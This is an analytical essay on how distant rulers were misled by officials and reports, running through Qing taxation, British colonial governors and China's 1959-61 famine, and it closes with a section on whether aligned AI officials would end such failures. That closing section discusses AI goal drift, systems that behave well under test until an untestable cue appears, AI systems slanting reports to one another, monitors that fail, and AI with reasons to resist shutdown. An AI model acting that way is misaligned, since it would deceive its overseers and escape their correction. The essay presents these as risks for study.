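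Qing emperors claimed nearly unlimited power over their subjects but collected very little tax. *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011, a draft published in revised form in 2014) attributes this to the size of the country. The emperor wanted to avoid rebellion, so he had a reason not to take too much from the peasants. His officials served short terms and had less to lose from a rebellion years later. Because he could not watch them across so large a country, he had to keep taxes low enough to leave room for what they would extort.

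Suppose peasants revolt if they lose more than 30% of their harvest. In a district that produces 100 units, the limit is 30. If unwatched officials extort 20, the emperor can take only 10 without causing a revolt. If close monitoring kept extortion down to 5, he could take 25.

Economic growth does not necessarily help the emperor. If output rises to 150, the limit rises to 45. If extortion grows in proportion, from 20 to 30, he can collect 15. But officials in richer districts also have more to steal, and if monitoring is costly, extortion may grow faster than output. If it reaches 38, he can collect only 7, less than before the boom. The figures are invented, but Sng's model has this structure and implies that an expanding economy can weaken the state.

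Distance made monitoring harder. When rebels captured the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to travel about 1,000 kilometers to Beijing. Large countries also vary more in crops, climate and income, so officials have to adapt central policies to local conditions. Sng points out that this makes it harder for the emperor to tell whether an official who departs from the rules is corrupt or sensible. This problem would remain even if messages arrived instantly, because it comes from the center's ignorance of local conditions.

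Sng found the geographical pattern the model predicts. Near Beijing, people paid more land tax per head, and counties were smaller, so each magistrate covered less land. Both patterns held after he controlled for other regional differences. Tax revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined, although the population grew from less than 150 million in 1650 to more than 400 million in 1850. The government began to cut back on public works and services in the second half of the eighteenth century, before the rebellions that started in 1796 and well before Western powers forced China open.

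The evidence on distance is a correlation, and regions far from Beijing may have differed in ways that Sng could not measure. Transport costs could produce a similar pattern, since hauling grain across a continent makes little sense. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the Qing collected most of their revenue in silver, which is much cheaper to move. The timing rules out the rebellions and the Western powers as causes of the original decline, but it does not establish that corruption was the cause, because the decline occurred once, in one country, while other things were also changing.

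### The comparison with Japan

*Asia's little divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) compares Qing China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1600 to 1868. Sng and Moriguchi chose Japan because it resembled China in most respects except size. Both countries relied on small rice farms, had long periods of stable rule, and drew on Confucian ideas of government. The shogun directly controlled only 15% of Japan's farmland. About 260 other lords held most of the rest and ran their own domains, so the paper compares China with the shogun's domain alone.

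| | China proper | The shogun's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Relative area | Almost 90 | 1 |
| Layers of government | 4 | 2 |
| Local magistrates | About 1,500 | 40–50 |
| People under each magistrate | 100,000 (1700) to 300,000 (1850) | 50,000–100,000 |
| Time for an urgent document | Up to 10 days, Beijing to Shanghai | 4 days, Edo to Osaka |
| Tax revenue as a share of income, around 1840 | At most 2% | More than 15% |

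Magistrates in China and Japan did much the same work, collecting taxes and settling disputes, and their rulers moved them from post to post. The shogun's revenue grew with the population, while China's revenue fell after 1750. The shogun also did better over a longer period at providing public goods such as coinage, famine relief and forest protection.

The revenue figures are rough. Sng and Moriguchi estimated income in both countries from the grain that people needed to survive, so both shares are probably too high. The difference between them is more reliable, because living standards seem to have been similar and the Chinese total includes several taxes while the Japanese one includes only the land tax. The comparison also counts against two explanations historians commonly give for China's low taxes, Confucian benevolence and the absence of rival states, since Japan had the same ideals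 and no rival states either. China also had more reason than Japan to raise money for defense, because it faced the steppe.

A comparison of two countries still cannot show that size made the difference, because the countries also differed in other ways. The shogun, for example, lived among hundreds of other lords, unlike the emperor. Within Japan, the other lords generally collected more tax per head than the shogun did, and their domains were usually much smaller than his. This is weak evidence that a ruler can watch his officials more closely in a small territory, since rulers of small domains may instead have needed to tax more heavily to pay their fixed costs.

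Modern studies suggest that distance matters even with fast communication, because telephones do not fully replace visits or a nearby public. Sng and Moriguchi cite Xavier Giroud's finding that factories became more productive and profitable when the travel time from company headquarters fell. They also cite Filipe Campante and Quoc-Anh Do's finding that American states with isolated capital cities have more corruption.

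On this account, better monitoring would move money from officials to the ruler. In the example district that produces 100 units, the peasants lose 30 whether officials extort 20 or 5. They gain only if the ruler spends his larger share on something useful to them, such as dikes or granaries. Sng and Moriguchi assume he has a reason to do so, because he expects to own the country for a long time and wants it to stay productive. A ruler who expected to lose power soon would have no such reason, and a more reliable administration would just help him take more.

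### Weak administration as a promise

*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2017) explains the same low taxes differently. In their model, nobody can hold the emperor to his word. He could promise his tax collectors high salaries in exchange for honest work, but in a crisis he could take the money back. The collectors know this, so high salaries do little to make them loyal.

In the model, the emperor solves this problem by leaving part of the tax collectors' income hidden. He pays them low salaries, asks for low taxes, and lets them take an unrecorded extra amount from the peasants. Because he does not know how much the collectors have or where they keep it, he would gain little by trying to confiscate it, so they can believe his promise to leave them alone. Ma and Rubin conclude that an absolute ruler may do best to invest little in administration, even if he could afford a better one.

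Suppose a collector could earn 50 a year in private business, and the emperor seizes all the wealth he can see in one year out of three. A salary of 60 is then worth only 40 on average, so the collector turns the job down. A salary of 10 with a hidden income of 45 is worth about 52, so he accepts. If a perfect monitoring system lets the emperor see the whole 55, it is worth only about 37 to the collector, and he leaves. The emperor could offer a higher salary, but he would also be more tempted to seize a larger visible fortune.

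The two accounts predict opposite effects of perfect monitoring. According to Sng, it would stop extortion, letting the emperor raise taxes and provide more public goods. Ma and Rubin's account implies that it would destroy the arrangement that kept officials loyal, unless something else prevented the emperor from confiscating their wealth. They argue that several European governments could pay good salaries and collect high taxes because representative institutions limited what the ruler could seize. With such limits in place, a government can monitor its officials without making them fear confiscation.

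The Qing record does not settle which account is right. Both predict low official taxes and widespread unofficial ones, and Ma and Rubin say that Sng's account of extortion is consistent with their own. They mainly object that he treats China's size as given, whereas an emperor might accept a larger, less governable territory because conquering a dangerous neighbor removes a threat. Sng's finding that taxes fell with distance slightly favors his account, since it shows that revenue was higher where monitoring was easier. But Ma and Rubin could reply that the emperor left much unmonitored even near Beijing. The best test would be a case in which an absolute ruler suddenly gained much better monitoring but could still confiscate freely, and Qing history before 1850 has no such case.

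If Ma and Rubin are right, the effect of AI depends heavily on whether it monitors officials or replaces them. AI that monitored tax collectors would expose their hidden income and bring back the emperor's temptation to seize it. AI that collected the taxes itself would have no wealth to lose, so the emperor would not need to promise it anything. But merchants and landowners would still have wealth he could seize. Ma and Rubin draw on the economic historian Avner Greif's argument that an ineffective administration makes property safer by making confiscation harder. An efficient administration would therefore remove a protection that subjects had never needed to write into law.

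### Governors of the British Empire

The British Empire provides better evidence about individual officials, because the Colonial Office kept detailed records and moved governors between colonies. The Secretary of State for the Colonies depended on each governor for information about his colony and could do little more than choose good governors and dismiss bad ones. Until 1930 he appointed governors at his own discretion, and this patronage often favored people he knew.

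*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2017) tracks the careers of 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. It excludes India because a separate office ran it. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestors, were both aristocrats, or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers changed about every three years, usually because of elections or cabinet reshuffles in London, while a governor's term was six years. A governor could therefore gain or lose a connection without moving or doing anything differently.

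This allowed Xu to compare the same man in the same colony with and without a friend in London. During the patronage period, a governor raised 4% less revenue a year when he was connected. Most of the shortfall came from customs duties, and connected governors granted more exemptions from trade taxes. They also invested less. Their colonies had more reported unrest, and members of Parliament spoke of them more negatively. Connected governors still received posts with salaries about 10% higher.

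After a 1930 reform gave an independent board oversight of appointments, connected governors performed no worse than others and lost their advantage in promotion. These estimates come from the 2017 draft, and the version Xu published in 2018 reports the same pattern.

The comparison within a governor's term is the strongest causal evidence in these studies. A governor's talent, background and colony are the same before and after a new minister arrives, so they cannot explain the change. The effect of the reform is less certain. The Depression and new tariffs also changed colonial finances in the 1930s, but they affected both connected and unconnected governors, and would explain the result only if the effects differed between the two groups. The reform is the most likely explanation because both gaps closed together.

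One weakness is that the governors themselves reported the revenue figures, on standard forms they had to send to London every year, and a connected governor might have filled them in less carefully. But the newspaper reports and parliamentary debates support the same conclusion, so differences in reporting are unlikely to explain the whole result. Another weakness is that revenue measures how well a governor served London, while merchants may have been glad to pay less duty.

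Xu also tried to measure the harm from appointing the wrong governors, separately from the harm of weakening the incentives of governors already in office. He used the fixed six-year rotation to predict when a post would fall vacant and who might be minister at the time. Each additional year under a connected governor reduced revenue growth over the whole appointment by 13 percentage points. He also estimated that each such year during the patronage period was associated with a tax share of GDP that was 0.7 percentage points lower in 2010. This result needs more caution because much happened to former colonies between independence and 2010.

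The minister was the source of the revenue loss in Xu's main comparison. The same governor worked less hard once he had a friend in London, and another man with the same protection would probably have done the same. In the terms of the formal models, this is a failure by the principal. The reform reduced it without giving the Colonial Office better information about the colonies. Accurate AI reports on every governor's performance would have been little use to a minister who wanted to promote his friends anyway.

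Hill's *The Agency Problem of Empire* studies how governors' pay changed as the telegraph let London monitor its colonies more closely. The telegraph reached colonies at different times, and Hill compares its spread with governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911. If the Colonial Office had kept governors honest by overpaying them, as in Becker and Stigler's model, the telegraph should have let it pay less by making misconduct easier to detect. Hill concludes that the Colonial Office relied mainly on what economists call residual claimancy, in which an official keeps some of what is left after he has met his obligations. He therefore gains from running the colony well and needs less monitoring.

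Hill treats the arrival of the telegraph as unrelated to governors' pay. This is plausible for some colonies, but companies and governments had reasons to lay cables first to places with more trade or military value, and governors of important colonies earned more. Xu also reports that each post carried a fixed salary, so the Colonial Office may have been slow to cut pay even if the telegraph reduced the premium it needed to offer. The telegraph's effect on what governors did would test the role of distance more directly than its effect on their pay.

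## Case histories of reports and records that misled the center

Statistics on taxes and governors show what a ruler lost by governing from a distance, but histories of particular failures are more likely to show what he believed at the time or who could have corrected him. In the deadliest of these failures, China's famine of 1959–1961, the central government exported grain while people starved in the provinces that had grown it.

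### A famine in the best farmland

In 1958, Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly. It took millions of workers off the land and put farming under large communes. Food production per person fell by about 15% in 1959. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed the campaign's launch, most of them in the countryside.

This fall was not large enough to explain the deaths. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed about 800 to stay alive, averaged over adults, children and the old. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others.

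In the first two years of the famine, but not in other years, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, even though one would expect the poorest farmland to suffer most. Because officials had falsified harvest figures at the time, Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by birth year in 511 counties. Among people born around the time of the famine, fewer survived in counties where conditions favored grain.

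Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state collected grain. It tried to take everything beyond what farmers needed to eat and sow, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It set each region's quota before the harvest, using production from two or more years earlier because officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest. When harvests fell by a similar percentage everywhere, the productive regions lost the most grain but still owed the old quota.

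In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but in one year in five both harvests fall by 20%. The planner takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year, which gives everyone the same amount to eat on average. The first two rows below come from this example, and the other two apply different rules to the same poor harvest.

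| | A eats | B eats | The city eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest, fixed quotas | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Poor harvest, fixed quotas | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Poor harvest, quotas adjusted to the true figures | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Poor harvest, quotas adjusted to a false report that A grew 300 | 45 | 145 | 145 |

With fixed quotas, A goes hungry in a poor year although the country has enough food for everyone. Adjusting the quotas to the harvest would prevent this, but only if the planner gets true reports. If A's officials claimed 300 tons instead of 200 and the planner believed them, A would keep less than half of what it needs, much less than under the fixed quota.

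The Chinese government had a reason to prefer a fixed grain quota to one that changed with reported harvests. Local leaders had often understated harvests to keep grain for themselves or their neighbors, and others had overstated them to win favor. A fixed quota removes much of the reward for lying in either direction, so it was partly a defense against dishonest officials. But it also left the government unable to use honest reports.

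Meng and colleagues estimated how many people died because of the quotas by comparing each province's death rate with the gap between its expected and actual harvests. They attribute 32–43% of the famine's deaths to the quotas, depending on what else they control for. They treat this figure as a rough calculation, and it cannot separate the harm done by taking too much grain from the harm done by sending relief too late.

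### What the provinces knew

Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, describe how local Chinese officials competed to announce record yields, which people called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 metric tons per hectare. By September a claim from Qinghai had reached 64 tons per hectare, and one for rice in Guangdong had reached about 450, many times what good modern farms produce. All 22 provinces in their data overstated the 1958 harvest, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

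The central government discounted the reported harvests, but by too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. The ruler in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how large the bias in his reports is, but Tan knew only its direction and badly underestimated its size. In 1959 the government cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth and exported 4.16 million tons of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

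Fan and colleagues inferred who knew about the famine from how each level of government used the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to the villages. By 1959 at the latest, officials in harder-hit provinces were selling more grain back. Beijing did not ease its demands on those provinces until 1961, by which time about 15 million people had died. Once relief began, deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961.

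So the truth was lost between the provincial capitals and Beijing, and the officials best placed to correct the false figures were the ones who had sent them. This inference assumes that Beijing would have acted on better information. Fan and colleagues argue that it would have, because peasants were the party's base of support and Mao changed course when he accepted the news. But they also mention that a few local officials reported shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and months later they replied that the problem was under control. Beijing therefore had some warning and failed to pursue it.

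The central government had also closed most other ways the news could have reached it. Private grain markets were illegal, so prices could not rise to signal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the reported record yields, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the true figures in case Beijing later asked for them.

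The error was still detectable, because some true figures existed and anyone who visited a starving village could see the famine. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, and Mao may not have heard of the deaths until late October 1960. He then sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to report what they found.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the quotas were rigid by design. After floods in 1954, Beijing cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent the province extra grain. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests tended to give up less grain. Meng and colleagues describe the 1954 relief as out of proportion to local losses, and Beijing could easily learn of a flood because nobody can hide one. Even so, the pattern across the other years makes it likely that Beijing's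 ignorance of harvests caused part of the rigidity that Meng and colleagues measured.

The false reports may have caused deaths that the estimate of 32–43% leaves out. Meng and colleagues calculated expected harvests from data that excluded the exaggerated claims of 1958, but the government was using those claims to plan. Honest reports from every county would have removed the exaggeration, but they would have saved few lives unless Beijing was also willing to change quotas after the harvest.

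### Promotion and fear

The provincial officials may have lied to win promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, linked excessive grain collection to the career incentives of provincial leaders, and Meng and colleagues cite their estimate that political radicalism explains about 16% of the deaths. That estimate is no longer safe to use, because the original data are unavailable and the editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable.

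A later paper, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), supports the same explanation. It compared full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members, who ranked below them and had more to gain from promotion. The difference in grain collection between the two groups was three times as large among those ranked near the line between them as it was overall. Leaders near that line should be similar in other respects, so comparing them is better than comparing all full members with all alternates. However, Kung also co-wrote the original study, and the test covers a small group of men.

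Officials also had reason to be afraid. In 1957 the party invited criticism and then punished the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025 draft), which covers about 1,400 counties, found that officials later exaggerated harvests more and took more grain in counties where the campaign had more victims, and that more people died there.

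Counties with radical leaders might have had both harsher purges and worse famines, so He and Wu also compared counties that came under Communist control at slightly different times in the civil war. The counties that the party took over later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. He and Wu found no sign that the purge had sped up the replacement of county party secretaries, so the most likely explanation is that it frightened the officials who remained.

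An official who had once exaggerated could not easily stop, because his quota rose with his claims and admitting an ordinary harvest would have exposed the earlier lie. Many officials accused farmers of hiding the missing grain and searched their homes for it. At a party meeting in 1959, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the false reports, and Mao purged him. According to Fan and colleagues, the purge scared local officials into reporting high yields again.

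An old Chinese story describes courtiers being punished for telling the truth. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century after the events, says that in 207 BCE Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his courtiers what it was. Some said nothing, some said a horse, and some said a deer. Zhao Gao later brought charges against those who had said it was a deer. Sima Qian's history also gives a second version, in which all the courtiers say it is a horse, and the emperor concludes that he is losing his mind and sends for a diviner.

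The story may be a legend. Sima Qian served the Han dynasty, which had replaced the Qin and had reason to make the last Qin rulers look foolish, and his two versions disagree. The mechanism is still clear. Everyone could see the animal, so Zhao Gao learned from their answers only who was willing to contradict him. Once he had removed those people, the emperor could no longer count on hearing the truth about things he could not see for himself. Asking more courtiers would not have helped, because they all feared Zhao Gao.

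Sima Qian also tells how the emperor discouraged honest reports. When an envoy came back from the east with news of a rebellion, the emperor had him jailed. He was pleased when later envoys told him that the rebels were only bandits and that local officials had caught them all. Zhao Gao was an agent deceiving his principal, but here the principal caused the failure, and new envoys would also have learned to hide bad news.

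### More paper than a ruler could read

Philip II of Spain (reigned 1556–1598) was unusually well informed. Macpherson (2000), reviewing the historian Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II*, describes a king who had maps, surveys and questionnaires and had visited many of his European lands. Good couriers covered up to 185 kilometers a day, and Philip often received European news well before his opponents did. News from overseas was slower and more expensive.

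Philip II's difficulties began once the papers reached his desk. Replies were so slow that his viceroy in Naples, Cardinal Granvelle, joked, "If death came from Spain, we should all be immortal." Christianity Today's *Philip the Imprudent* (2015) says Philip read, annotated and signed hundreds of documents a day. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *An early modern guide to information overload*, petitions alone reached up to 16,000 in one year, or about 44 a day. At ten minutes each, they would have taken him more than seven hours a day.

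Philip had as many as fourteen councils, but their duties overlapped and he wanted to judge even minor business himself. He tried delegating, setting priorities and asking for shorter documents, but this did not work well because he still insisted on making every important decision. The Herald quotes a complaint from 1584 that petty details left him no time for what mattered most. Macpherson adds that Philip's military commanders were increasingly men who agreed with him, so they were less likely to tell him which of his plans were bad.

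The information was accurate, and little of the European news arrived too late to use. It reached the king but did not inform his decisions, because he could not give each matter enough attention. He could have corrected this by letting his councils and viceroys decide more matters themselves. Faster couriers would have made his backlog grow faster. Williamson described the same limit for a chief executive whose time is fully occupied.

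The damage done by the overload is harder to judge. During the Armada's attack on England in 1588, Philip's detailed orders left its commander, the Duke of Medina Sidonia, no room to use his own judgment. Yet Parker thinks the weather and the better English ships mattered more. Philip also fought almost constantly and issued four decrees of bankruptcy for Castile. Carr (1998), in *Managing a global empire*, says Philip considered it his duty as a Catholic monarch to keep his inheritance intact. Even without the overload, a king with that sense of duty would have had more wars than he could pay for.

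Parker thinks Philip often delayed on purpose, while his reviewer, Macpherson, finds this too generous and sees indecision. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart because a king might leave a letter unanswered whether he was patient or overwhelmed.

Reading fewer petitions would have saved Philip time, but a secretary who threw out the trivial ones might also have thrown out subjects' complaints about local officials. Without those complaints, the king would have had to trust the officials' own reports. Not Even Past's *All Eyes on the Petition* discusses research on how paperwork in the Spanish empire gave people low in the social order a way to approach the state.

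The founder of China's Ming dynasty gave himself a similar burden in 1380 when he abolished the office of chancellor, which had coordinated the government. In eight days in 1384 he received more than a thousand memorials, the reports and requests that officials sent to the throne, on more than three thousand matters. Under later emperors, a small group of scholars called the Grand Secretariat read each memorial and attached a slip with a proposed reply, and the emperor wrote the final answer in red ink. Often he only had to copy the slip, and in time emperors left much of the copying to palace eunuchs.

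Although the secretaries formally only gave advice, their drafts tended to become the emperor's decisions. An emperor could accept a draft in a minute, but to reject it he had to read the memorial and think of something better. With hundreds waiting, he could do this for only a few. After the Wanli emperor came to the throne as a child in 1572, the senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, largely ran the government for ten years with the help of the chief eunuch.

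A drafter could gain this power without falsifying anything. The original memorial was still there under the slip, so the emperor could check any draft he liked. But if he stopped checking, he also stopped learning how often the drafts were wrong. He could have found out by answering a few randomly chosen memorials before reading the slips, then comparing his answers with the drafts. Other Ming officials could catch some bad decisions later. Supervising secretaries could send an edict back for reconsideration, and censors could criticize it.

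### Forests and villages that matched the records

Scott's best-known cases, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), involve information that never entered a report. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony learned to calculate how much timber a forest would yield. They then replanted forests to suit the calculation, with same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The first generation grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had left rich soil. Later generations did worse, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20–30% within two or three generations of pure spruce.

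Spruce takes about eighty years to mature, so the foresters who planted the first trees did not live to see the decline. For most of that time the ledgers were accurate and showed success. The mistake was the earlier choice to record only timber. Peasants who had relied on the old forest for other things noticed their loss at once, but they may not have foreseen the damage to the soil, so listening to them might have corrected only part of the error.

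In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976, many of them by force. It wanted to give scattered families schools, clinics and clean water, and to modernize their farming. Officials were under pressure to show how many people they had moved, and they often chose sites along roads with little attention to soil or water. Many farmers therefore had to work unfamiliar land or walk a long way to their old fields. Food production fell and the country had to import large amounts of grain, though drought also contributed.

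The farmers could have prevented this mistake, because they knew which land held water in a dry year and had every reason to tell the planners. But the planners saw scattered fields as a sign of backwardness and did not ask. A more accurate count of families or a better map of the roads would only have helped them carry out the same plan faster.

Scott's critics answer that people need states to keep records. DeLong, for example, argues that a state which knows too little cannot protect anyone. The historian Simon Szreter makes a similar case from English parish registers in *The Right of Registration* (2007). England began keeping these registers of baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538, and ordinary people could use them to prove their age, parentage or right to inherit. Later the registers also helped them show which parish owed them poor relief. Without a record, they would have found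 it harder to prove any of this to a hostile official.

One of Scott's own examples shows how crude records can harm taxpayers. From 1798 France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, because an assessor could count these from outside. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings, which harmed their health for more than a century. A record of each house's value would have been more intrusive but would have allowed a fairer tax. China's famine also supports the critics, because Beijing could not send grain to the right villages without knowing which ones had none.

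Scott accepts much of this. He writes that a society the state cannot read hinders public welfare as well as plunder. In his account, simplified records lead to the worst disasters only when combined with an uncritical faith in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Of these four conditions, only the records have to do with information. His critics are right that simplified records can help people, but his cases show the danger of letting planners use them when a farmer who says the new field is dry cannot get the plan changed.

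### Cases chosen for their failures

Writers picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so they show how reports can mislead a ruler but not how often it happens. In 1743 and 1744, by contrast, Qing officials relieved a severe drought in northern China by surveying households and bringing in grain from elsewhere. Like Mao's officials, they reported through several levels to an autocrat, so officials in such a hierarchy do not always hide a famine. Estimating the risk fairly would require a list of droughts chosen without regard to how they ended.

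The famine studies by Meng and colleagues and by He and Wu partly avoid this problem because they compare badly affected places with less affected ones. They can identify what made the famine worse in some parts of China than in others, but they cannot show how another government would have handled the same harvest. Hindsight distorts the single cases more. A historian who knows that the Armada failed can find the one letter that mattered, whereas Philip had to find it among hundreds. Historians can also see Philip's habits because he governed in writing. A king who decided everything in conversation could have made the same mistakes and left little evidence of them.

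Case histories leave out errors that nobody discovered. The mistakes described here were discovered because many people died, trees failed, or people remembered what the official record left out. If a province reported something false and no second record or witness survived, historians have nothing to compare the report with and will probably repeat it as fact. The surviving cases therefore can't show whether such errors were common or very rare in old empires.

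## The argument that AI officials would remove these failures

Many of the failures in these histories began with a person's motives or limits, such as a provincial official's fear of a purge or a king's lack of time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that a future state could do without such people. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could build an institution that competently pursued almost any goal for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. Their subject is the long-term future, but their argument implies that much of what weakened old empires came from relying on human staff.

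### The premises

The strongest case for AI administration combines their argument with one about the cost of size:

1. AI systems can do all the work a state needs to survive, from gathering information to commanding its army.
2. The state can store its goals and records indefinitely without losing anything.
3. Its builders can give the systems goals that match the state's own. AI researchers call such systems aligned.
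4. The state can keep those goals from drifting as the systems learn.
5. Systems that share a goal have no reason to deceive one another, so the state can grow without losing control of its parts.
6. Once the state dominates its rivals militarily and economically, nobody on Earth can overthrow it.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do the work. They call their arguments about storage and continued dominance solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. The premise about growth comes from the computer engineer Wei Dai.

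If the premises hold, several old dangers disappear. Guards and generals cannot stage a coup if they are aligned machines. A state also does not need to worry about the next generation of officials, because AI systems do not age and it can keep copies of them in many places. The effect of aging may be small, however. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

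### Storage, resets and votes

Stored records are the easiest part to protect from errors. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each digit, and accidents corrupt one copy in a thousand. If it goes by the majority, it reads the wrong digit about three times in a million, or about once in 100 million with five copies. The same method works for calculation, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. The duplication needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much per step as one with a million.

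An order stored this way would reach the thousandth office in the same words as the first. In Williamson's formula, the share of the message that survives each level would be 1 instead of 0.9, so adding levels would lose none of it. But error correction protects only the data and the program's execution. A program that runs perfectly can still leave the most important sentence out of a summary, and error correction would also preserve a false harvest figure.

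Error correction does not stop goals from drifting either. An AI official has to learn about its district to be useful, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that this learning might change its goals, particularly if these are mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as they seem to be in people. They suggest resetting systems often to a version that has passed its tests. For an important decision, the state could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order, and compare their answers. It could also have many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote.

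If eleven AI systems each answer one question in ten wrongly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong about once in 3,400 questions. Finnveden and colleagues recommend such a vote only against drift that is effectively random, and copies of one model may well make the same mistakes.

Resets also have a drawback, because a system that the state resets every morning cannot get to know its district. For work that needs long experience, Finnveden and colleagues would leave the experienced system in place and have less experienced ones supervise and retest it. They concede that these supervisors might not be able to judge every action, though the supervisors could stop a catastrophic one. The state would again have an official who knows more than the people or machines checking its work. This would do little harm if the official's goals were still right, but the supervisors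 are there because those goals might have gone wrong.

### Why size might stop mattering

Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of an AGI, all aligned with one person, could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now. Large firms save money by spreading fixed costs over more output, but they lose some of those savings coordinating people who want different things. Copies with the same aim would avoid much of this loss.

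If the governor in Crawford and Sobel's model had no bias, he could report the exact food shortage and the ruler could believe him. The ruler could also safely leave the decision to him. An empire run by unbiased AI officials might therefore be less centralized than a human one, since each district's system could make decisions locally.

Dai's argument covers only the costs that come from different aims. Everyone in a large organization may want it to succeed but still not understand the whole plan, because the plan is too long to read and changes every week. AI systems could read faster, but they could also make longer plans. The systems may not share an aim either. If one company trains a system to maximize tax receipts and another trains one to prevent famine, each system has a reason to slant its reports to the other.

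### Honesty without pay or punishment

The argument is strongest for bribery. In Becker and Stigler's model, officials stay honest because they would lose a well-paid post if the ruler caught them taking bribes. An aligned AI official has no use for a bribe, so the state does not have to keep it honest with a high salary or hire inspectors who would need high salaries too.

But even a slight error in the official's goals would be a serious problem for the state. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies for unfaithful agents fit AI badly. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison do not deter them. In Becker and Stigler's terms, a misaligned system has something to gain and no rent to lose, so even perfect detection would not keep it honest. Engineers could build systems that cared about their own property or freedom, but this would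 create the conflicts of interest that the state wanted to remove and give the systems a reason to resist being switched off.

People would also struggle to monitor AI systems that work faster than they do and that the state chose because they outperform people. Kolt considers AI monitors promising but warns that they could fail in the same ways as the systems they watch. He also thinks that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence in unfamiliar situations. Rewarding good work would not prevent this kind of harm, because the official is already trying to do the job well.

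The best reply is that a state would have ways to test and monitor AI officials that it never had with human ones. No emperor could test a candidate governor in ten thousand simulated famines before appointing him, or read a record of everything he did in office. Kolt agrees that AI agents can log their actions in detail and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with humans. He also notes that finding out what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, is still an open scientific problem.

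Finnveden and colleagues point out that simulations can also miss a system that might behave well until it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not produce them. A long career in one district would also be expensive to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it met something plainly new, and would use tools that read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a state willing to pay for it could eventually make its AI highly transparent.

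Even perfectly loyal AI officials need someone to specify what they should do. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI system will often push to an extreme whatever its designers cared about but forgot to mention. The magistrate who neglected his dikes for a tax bonus had similarly incomplete instructions. He could still worry about a flood that nobody paid him to prevent, whereas an AI system would protect the dikes only if its goals included them.

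Part of the old problem would also move to the vendors that supply the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that agencies often depend on outside vendors and standard products, which weakens their control. Once AI has replaced the human experts, an agency may find it hard to take the work back because nobody there still knows how to do it. A ministry that has closed its training college would have to keep dealing with the vendor, whereas an empire could replace a dishonest governor with another man who knew how to govern.

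The ruler's subjects would also still have reasons to deceive him. In China, local leaders understated harvests to keep grain for their neighbors, and a farmer who reports to a machine has the same motive. Satellite images might reveal a false harvest report. A merchant who cannot bribe the tax system could still look for a description of his goods that lowers his tax, and if he found one, it would probably work in every district that used a copy of the same system.

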